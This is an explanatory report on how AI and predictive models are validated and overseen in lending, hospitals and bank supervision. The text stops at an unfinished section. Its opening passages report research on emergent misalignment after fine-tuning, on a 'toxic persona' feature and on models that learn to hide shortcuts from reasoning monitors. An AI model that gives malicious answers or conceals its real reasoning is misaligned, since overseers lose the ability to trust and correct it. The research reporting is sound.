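Here h is the activity at a middle layer of the model, d is the feature's direction and c, which is negative for subtraction, is the strength of the change. In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

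Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with the rest of their behavior. The steering test is good evidence that the feature influences the answers, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the result. The explanation is incomplete, though, since nine other features also had strong effects, and different training data activated different combinations of them.

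The feature may also give an early warning. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect health advice, the model became misaligned once 25% of the examples were wrong. The feature's activity had already risen at 5%, when the model still gave no misaligned answers on the ordinary test. To use this warning, a hospital would need access to the model's internal activity, which vendors of closed models don't usually give their customers.

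OpenAI's researchers quickly reversed most of the effect. They further trained the model trained on insecure code with 35 rounds of secure code, four examples in each, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Their model and data differed from OpenAI's, so this does not refute the earlier result, but a bank should retest a repaired model thoroughly instead of assuming that a few good examples have fixed it.

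### What this means for an organization's own records

The experiments show that fine-tuning can have effects far outside the subject of the training data. But the researchers deliberately chose or generated bad answers, and most replies in a bank's files are presumably reasonable, so the results don't establish that a bank or hospital would cause these effects by training on its own records.

Tests with more realistic data are fairly reassuring. OpenAI's team also trained GPT-4o on real human errors, including insecure code from public projects and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models were incoherent. The others gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

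Mixing in ordinary conversations may also reduce misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six small models on data that was half bad advice and half normal chat. Five showed negligible misalignment, but the sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. Dilution does not always prevent misalignment, since in OpenAI's test 25% bad health advice was enough to cause it even though the other 75% was correct.

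*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collects 49 fine-tuning datasets from this research, 41 of which reportedly cause emergent misalignment. This shows how easily researchers can produce the effect when they try, but not how often training on real records would produce it. None of the tests described here used a hospital's notes or the emails of a bank's financial advisers.

The danger is greatest when the records consistently contain the same kind of bad advice. If a bank trained a model on emails from years when its advisers pushed unsuitable investments, it would normally test the model on other emails from the same period. A model that reproduced the bad advice would then score well. The healthcare model had a similar flaw because it accurately predicted cost, which was the wrong target.

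The bank should therefore have experts check a sample of the replies before training. After training, it should ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions on unrelated topics, repeating each question many times. A third model, trained on correct replies in the same format, would help show whether any change came from the advice or from fine-tuning itself.

### Can written reasoning serve as the required explanation?

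Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender that sends this text to a refused applicant may not satisfy the European and US rules, which effectively require a faithful explanation, because a model can write a convincing argument that differs from how it reached its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues which found that written reasoning can systematically misrepresent what influenced a prediction.

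Training can make a model less likely to mention its shortcuts in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed more than a third of the remaining shortcuts.

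A lender could make the same mistake by penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentioned an applicant's neighborhood. The model might learn to stop mentioning the neighborhood but still use it in its decisions. Its explanations would then look fairer, and discrimination would be harder to detect.

Even a penalty unrelated to content can make a model's reasoning harder to follow. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a model had to track a series of coin flips. A penalty for long reasoning led it to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was computing.

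Written reasoning is still useful to developers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that monitoring it has been effective at detecting misbehavior, but warns that this may not survive changes in training or further scaling. When OpenAI's team rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, the model's reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Newer models may provide fewer such clues. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, notes that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor could and has more control over what it writes.

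For now, a lender should not use a model's written reasoning as the legal explanation for a refusal, but can test it as a hypothesis. If the reasoning gives a high card balance as the reason, the lender can lower the balance in the file, run the model again several times and see whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it changes, the balance mattered, but the model may also have used something that isn't in the reasoning.

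### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

A language model can help clinicians without making decisions for them. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Most Penda clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The tool sends the notes to GPT-4o at several points, such as after the diagnosis, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red alert before they continue, but they can reject its advice.

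*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table shows results for the main study period in March and April 2025. The error rates are calculated from the study's relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

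| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved, so managers began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them.

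These results are encouraging, but the doctors rated notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. Doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

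A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the decision support tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

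The two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for instance, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helps patients recover. The notes did improve, as in the earlier study.

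The tool could still be worthwhile. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and the language model costs about $0.04 per patient. If that estimate is right, preventing one failure costs about $8 in model fees. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

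Evidence on safety is mixed. In the 2025 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of cases and followed it only partly in 57%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, so ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than following bad advice.

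An earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found more harm. It covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024 at 16 Kenyan clinics, apparently Penda's. The system gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, the system fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's original notes.

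Penda's own staff had audited 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, a sample of 100 would contain no unsafe cases about three times in 10,000. The reviewers probably applied different standards, or the system changed between the two reviews. Either way, a hospital should have both its own staff and outsiders check its tool.

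### Do financial and medical decisions need another kind of model?

AI Consult works on notes, which are already text. Vandeventer and his coauthors argue that language models are the wrong basis for decisions that depend on numerical records, such as setting insurance prices or allocating capital. They want a model for these decisions to have four properties:

- It works from the original records, not from descriptions of them.
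- The same input always gives the same output.
- Users can trace each output to the records that produced it.
- Its stated uncertainty is accurate, and it declines to answer if the evidence is too thin.

They propose "Large Quantitative Models", which would learn from all of an organization's numerical records and have these properties by design. A language model would only translate users' questions and describe the results.

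Their mathematical argument is that a description loses information that no model can recover. Suppose a question has m possible answers, and after reading the description η bits of uncertainty remain. The probability of a wrong answer is then at least:

(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

For example, an insurer wants to know which of 1,025 price bands a claim belongs to, and a written summary leaves 64 equally likely. That is 6 bits of uncertainty, so any model that sees only the summary will be wrong at least half the time. (In this simple case, it will actually be wrong 63 times out of 64.)

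The theorem is correct but doesn't cover some of the most important decisions. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will default, the remaining uncertainty cannot exceed one bit, so the formula gives no useful limit. The theorem also doesn't apply if the language model receives the records themselves. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that an organization's full records are too large for a language model to process at once, and that the other three properties would still be missing. This is a good answer for an insurer's whole portfolio, but a loan application or a patient's chart may well fit.

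The 2026 clinical study *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* partly supports the argument. In it, a ChatGPT model predicted a complication of bleeding around the brain. In the main analysis, the model was not meaningfully worse than two experienced intensive care specialists at telling which patients were at risk. Its outputs were highly reproducible, which one would not expect from the position paper. But its confidence score was an unreliable guide to its accuracy, as the position paper predicts.

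The paper's main practical evidence comes from a cybersecurity system in which a specialized model chooses how to investigate suspicious activity and a language model writes the report. On events outside its training data, 91% of the system's alerts were correct and it caught 87% of the attacks. The paper compares it with other specialized detectors, so the result does not show that a language model would have made worse decisions. Wild also co-wrote the study of that system, and all three authors are affiliated with a company that develops quantitative models of the kind they recommend. They disclose the affiliation and acknowledge that the system lacks some of the properties they call for.

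The paper presents tool use as the strongest objection to its view, since a language model can pass a calculation to other software. It replies that this concedes the point, because the other software then does the quantitative reasoning. That reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for a new class of model, because a bank can already connect a language model to a readable model, such as an explainable boosting machine. The paper reports no test in which a model covering a whole bank, insurer or hospital made better decisions than separate models for each task.

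A lender could already use a language model to extract an applicant's income and debts from documents, a validated credit model to calculate the score and the reasons for it, and the language model again to put those reasons into plain words. Staff would need to check both the extracted data and the final wording. If the language model misread the income, the credit model would accurately explain a decision based on the wrong figure, and if the language model reworded a reason inaccurately, the applicant would receive an explanation that the credit model never produced.

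## A hospital sepsis alarm that performed worse than its vendor reported

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. The company supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is high.

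In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of this model at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. Epic had built the model with data from three other organizations, so this was an external validation, a test on patients from a health system whose data the developer had not used. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

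### What the alarm caught and missed

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their published counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays, but its sensitivity was only 33%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of all stays, 12% of those with an alert (the positive predictive value) and 5% of those without one, so the absence of an alert gave staff little reassurance.

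Across the hospital, this comes to about 22 newly flagged patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. Another five patients a day had sepsis that the model missed. A nurse who checked one newly flagged patient per shift would find a case of sepsis about once every eight shifts. Doctors would often already be treating it. Only 183 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so the nurse would find such a patient about once every 38 shifts. These figures count only the first alert for each stay, and repeated alerts would add to the work.

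### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh objects to Epic's definition because billing practices vary between hospitals and clinicians miss some cases, but he does not think that Epic miscalculated. Like the healthcare algorithm that predicted cost, the model may have been reasonably good at predicting the wrong outcome, which was sepsis that someone had already noticed.

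The model's inputs made this worse, because they included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that reacts to the order can look accurate without telling the doctor anything new. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

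| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these signs came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The last row is therefore the most relevant to a doctor who wants an early warning, and it shows that the model did no better than chance.

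Some of this drop occurs because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So the timing probably explains more than half of the drop in Epic's model, and reliance on treatment explains much of the rest.

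Epic's original model was a logistic regression, so a hospital that saw the weight on antibiotics could have suspected the problem. The hospital would still have needed a test like this one to measure the problem.

The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan Medicine is a large referral center, so its patients may be harder to assess than those in Epic's data.

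Drift is another possible cause. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a STAT analysis in which the algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly over time. The 2021 study covered less than eleven months, so it cannot show how much drift contributed to the gap. Drift can also leave the AUC unchanged. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, but produced very different numbers of alerts. A hospital should therefore track the number of alerts as well as the AUC, much as banks use the population stability index to track shifts in their data.

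### Epic's reply

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes Epic's response to the 2021 study. Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on ordinary wards would need a higher one. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

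The threshold argument is weak. A score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed sepsis cases above 67%. Changing the threshold would not have improved the AUC of 0.63.

The 183 patients are a better argument, because a hospital might accept 38 checks to find one untreated case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what staff do with the alerts. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, ran a randomized trial in its emergency department, with alerts sent to pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses. It reported that patients whose care team had access to the Epic warning system received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital. The trial covered only one department in one hospital, but it suggests that even a mediocre model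 can help if the right people respond to its alerts.

### How the revised model performs

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that did not exist when Epic developed the first version.

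Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. Each had retrained the model on its own records. To compare them fairly, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
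|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

On the same patients, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the revision is a clear improvement. But no single threshold would suit all four systems. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest positive predictive value, because sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon.

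The results leave out some patients whom the model cannot help, because Epic advises against relying on its scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high, because under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as a case only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, so this effect is unlikely to be large.

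Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by recording the model's scores for 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern US, without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's and 0.85 under one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The model and the patients were the same each time, so a vendor could make its product look better or worse by choosing a definition.

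The revised model did not lose accuracy when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, its AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They still conclude that the model does not lose accuracy when limited to scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis. However, in the earlier study by Kamran and colleagues, lactate was the most common first sign of treatment, at 47% of sepsis cases. The revised model is much better than chance before treatment begins, but some of its accuracy still seems to come from doctors already suspecting sepsis.

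An AUC can also hide how often staff see false alarms. Most studies give each hospital stay one score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using a version of the model without local retraining. Across 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Boston, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then checked each hour whether a high score preceded sepsis within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. By this measure, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

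Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts for a period after each one, such as eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell further, to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one. A hospital should test its silencing rule along with the model.

In a statement to TechTarget, Epic cites the four-system study as independent validation. The study's AUC supports this, but the study also found many false alarms and large differences between hospitals. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model, while 95 used the new one.

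### TREWS and lower death rates

The strongest claim for a sepsis alarm concerns TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, sold by Bayesian Health. A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* followed its use at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports this as a relative reduction of 18.7%.

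All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones. It did not compare hospitals with and without the alarm. It also did not randomize response times, so quick responses may have come with other advantages.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die, and 1,000 are on busy wards, where 18% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts quickly on the well-staffed wards and 40% on the busy ones, but quick confirmation does not affect survival. The death rate would still be 14% among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly and 16.5% among the others. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, which reduces this problem, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. The bias could also make quick confirmation look less helpful than it is, because clinicians may respond fastest to the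 sickest patients.

Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a company press release, states that patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on the alerts in time. This correctly describes an association, but a hospital that installs the system should not expect deaths to fall by 18%. The release also reports that doctors confirmed about one in three cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12% for Epic's original model, because a doctor's confirmation after seeing an alert is a different measure from meeting fixed criteria for sepsis.

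Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after comparison in which patients' odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. A weakness of such comparisons is that staff who are more alert to sepsis may also record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patient survived. The MetroHealth trial is better evidence of cause and effect than either of these studies, although it tested an older and less accurate model.

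### When a manufacturer can change a model without a new review

A retrained model is no longer the one that researchers or regulators tested. Medical device manufacturers generally need to make a new submission to the FDA before they change a device significantly, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A model that needs retraining every year could therefore require a new submission every year, and its manufacturer might prefer to leave an outdated version in use.

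A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer should provide:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
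- an assessment of their impact

If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make any change consistent with it without another submission. Other significant changes still need a new review.

Suppose FDA has cleared an invented sepsis alarm for adults, and its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model once a year with the same inputs. The manufacturer must test each new version on 20,000 recent hospital stays that it did not use for training. The AUC must be at least 0.85, and at the score that catches 60% of cases, the positive predictive value must be at least 15%. The manufacturer considers three updates:

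| Update | AUC | Positive predictive value | Allowed without a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on last year's adult patients | 0.87 | 18% | Yes |
| The same, with a different year's data | 0.87 | 12% | No, because it fails the plan's test |
| Extending the alarm to children | 0.93 | 25% | No, because the plan covers only adults |

The update for children has the best results, but the FDA has not reviewed whether the alarm is suitable for children or whether this test is adequate for them.

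If this manufacturer defined sepsis by billing codes and treatment times, as Epic originally did, a model that merely copied doctors' suspicions could pass the plan's tests every year. The manufacturer could also retrain the model repeatedly until one version passed by luck, so the plan should limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each.

The FDA cleared the Bayesian Health alarm on April 30, 2026, but did not authorize a change control plan (FDA, 2026), so the company would generally need a new submission to change the model significantly.

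### Which prediction software counts as a medical device

Change control plans matter only for software that FDA regulates as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recaps the four criteria that software must meet to be exempt. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

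The main uncertainty for sepsis alarms is whether their urgency makes them medical devices under FDA's rules. FDA's 2022 guidance stated that software for time-critical decisions did not meet the third criterion for exemption, which concerns support for a professional's decision. The January 2026 version dropped that statement. Some readers concluded that urgent alarms could now be exempt, but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that this is wrong because several of the guidance's examples still treat time-critical software as a device. The National Law Review also found such language in at least one place, but thought FDA might have left it in by mistake.

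The most likely result for common types of software is:

| Software | Medical device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads chest X-rays | Yes | It analyzes medical images |
| Sepsis alarm that calls for immediate attention | Very probably | It supports a time-critical decision |
| Treatment recommendations for patients or their families | Yes | The exemption covers only health professionals |
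| List of treatment options for a doctor, with the evidence and time to review it | Probably not | It can meet all four criteria |

CITI Program, a training organization, also lists sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices. Yet Innolitics' *SAK · Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* shows only two products in FDA's category for sepsis software, and neither is from Epic. Bayesian Health's press release states that continuous sepsis monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight. The company has an interest in saying so, because it now has a clearance that competitors lack, but the short list of products supports its claim. FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets the law and does not by itself remove anything from hospitals.

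### How hospitals can test a model themselves

Without an FDA review, a hospital's own test may be the only independent check before the model affects patients. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, citing 2025 research by Nong and colleagues on US hospitals.

The silent test at Mass General Brigham is worth copying. The hospitals ran the model on live data for more than five months before deciding whether to use it, so a bad result would have harmed nobody. The researchers also checked a random sample of 35 patient records by hand to confirm that their software identified sepsis correctly. They found no drift, but five months is too short to rule it out, and a hospital would need to repeat the test regularly and after every retraining.

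Small hospitals may not have enough patients for this test. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study recorded only 102 cases of sepsis between them under the Sepsis-3 definition. If a model caught 60% of 102 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones or run the test for longer, but the patients or the model are more likely to change during a longer test.

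## How US bank supervisors moved from checking models to checking AI agents

US bank supervisors had published guidance on validating models by 2000. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued broader guidance, SR 11-7, that also covered how banks develop, use and govern models. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with looser guidance that excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, which take actions through software tools. More than six months later, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess both.

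### What the 2011 guidance expected of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can include expert judgment, but the output must be a number. A credit scoring system is therefore a model, but a chatbot that answers customers' questions probably is not.

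In this guidance, model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. Even an accurate model can create this risk if, for example, a bank uses a score it developed for credit cards to approve mortgages. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit also allege misuse, objecting to how staff used the model's estimates as well as to their accuracy.

The main safeguard in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The agencies explain that this takes incentives, competence and influence. A validator should not earn more for approving a model, needs enough technical knowledge to find mistakes, and needs enough authority that the bank can't ignore them. The agencies did not expect a model's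 users to provide this challenge alone, because users are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, a sales team might not mention that a model accepts too many bad borrowers, though it would soon complain if the model refused too many good ones.

Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** Validators assess the model's design, the data and the choice of inputs, and whether research and industry practice support them.
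- **Ongoing monitoring:** The bank checks that staff are using the model as intended and that changes in products, customers or markets have not made it unsuitable.
- **Outcomes analysis:** The bank compares predictions with what actually happened, including in periods that the developers did not use to build the model.

A bank needs all three checks because one can miss a problem that another catches. The healthcare algorithm that predicted cost would have done well in an outcomes analysis comparing its predictions with actual costs, but a design reviewer could have questioned the choice to predict cost. A design review can't reveal that a recession has made a sound credit model too optimistic.

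SR 11-7 also called on banks to review each model at least once a year and to apply the same standards to models bought from vendors. It covered banks of every size, although those with few models could do less.

### How a bank measures a change in its applicants

A lender may have to wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default, but it can see immediately whether its applicants have changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants in each score band today with the share when the bank developed the model:

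PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share in band i, taken from the development data, and aᵢ is the actual share now. A band adds zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign.

An invented lender divided its original applicants into five equal bands. Its latest applicants have lower scores:

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
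|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 26% | 0.016 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 20% | 14% | 0.021 |
| Highest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.147 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little has changed, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 deserves investigation, and a higher value means a major shift. This lender should therefore look for a cause. It could calculate the PSI for each input separately, which might show that incomes have fallen or that a new advertising campaign has attracted people with short credit histories.

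The PSI doesn't measure whether the scores are still accurate. Suppose the lender accepts only the top three bands, where 5%, 2% and 1% of borrowers defaulted in the development data. If those rates still hold, defaults among accepted borrowers should rise from 2.7% to 3.1%, because fewer of them now come from the best bands. If 6% have defaulted a year later, the outcomes analysis will show that the model now underestimates defaults. In a recession, defaults could also double in every band while the distribution of scores stayed the same, and the PSI would be zero.

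Small samples cause false alarms too. With five bands and only 50 applicants a month, the PSI would exceed 0.1 in about three months out of ten even if nothing had changed. A small lender would do better to combine several months of applications.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but changes their scope and force:

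| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Which banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
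| What model risk means | Potential for "adverse consequences" | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| If a bank does not follow it | The agencies expected banks' policies to be consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The amount of checking now depends largely on a model's materiality, which combines its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output. Purpose includes whether the bank needs the model to meet a regulatory requirement. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to record it and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

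When assessing a model's theoretical construction is impractical, the new guidance offers validators "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as alternatives. A validator could therefore use SHAP to examine a model made of hundreds of decision trees. But the FinRegLab study found that even the better SHAP tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal, so the validator would need to test the explanation tool as well as the credit model.

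The word "financial" in the new definition of model risk could matter to customers. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, a strict reading would count only the bank's loss, which may be just a little profit, and ignore the applicant's. The 2011 guidance also concentrated on harm to banks, though it included damage to their reputation. The Federal Reserve removed reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025. Refused applicants therefore depend mainly on other laws, including the duty to give reasons for a refusal, which neither version of the guidance changes.

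The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and its examiners' handbook on model risk. The OCC had begun to relax its approach in 2025, when it clarified that community banks did not have to validate their models every year.

### The case for the change and the case against it

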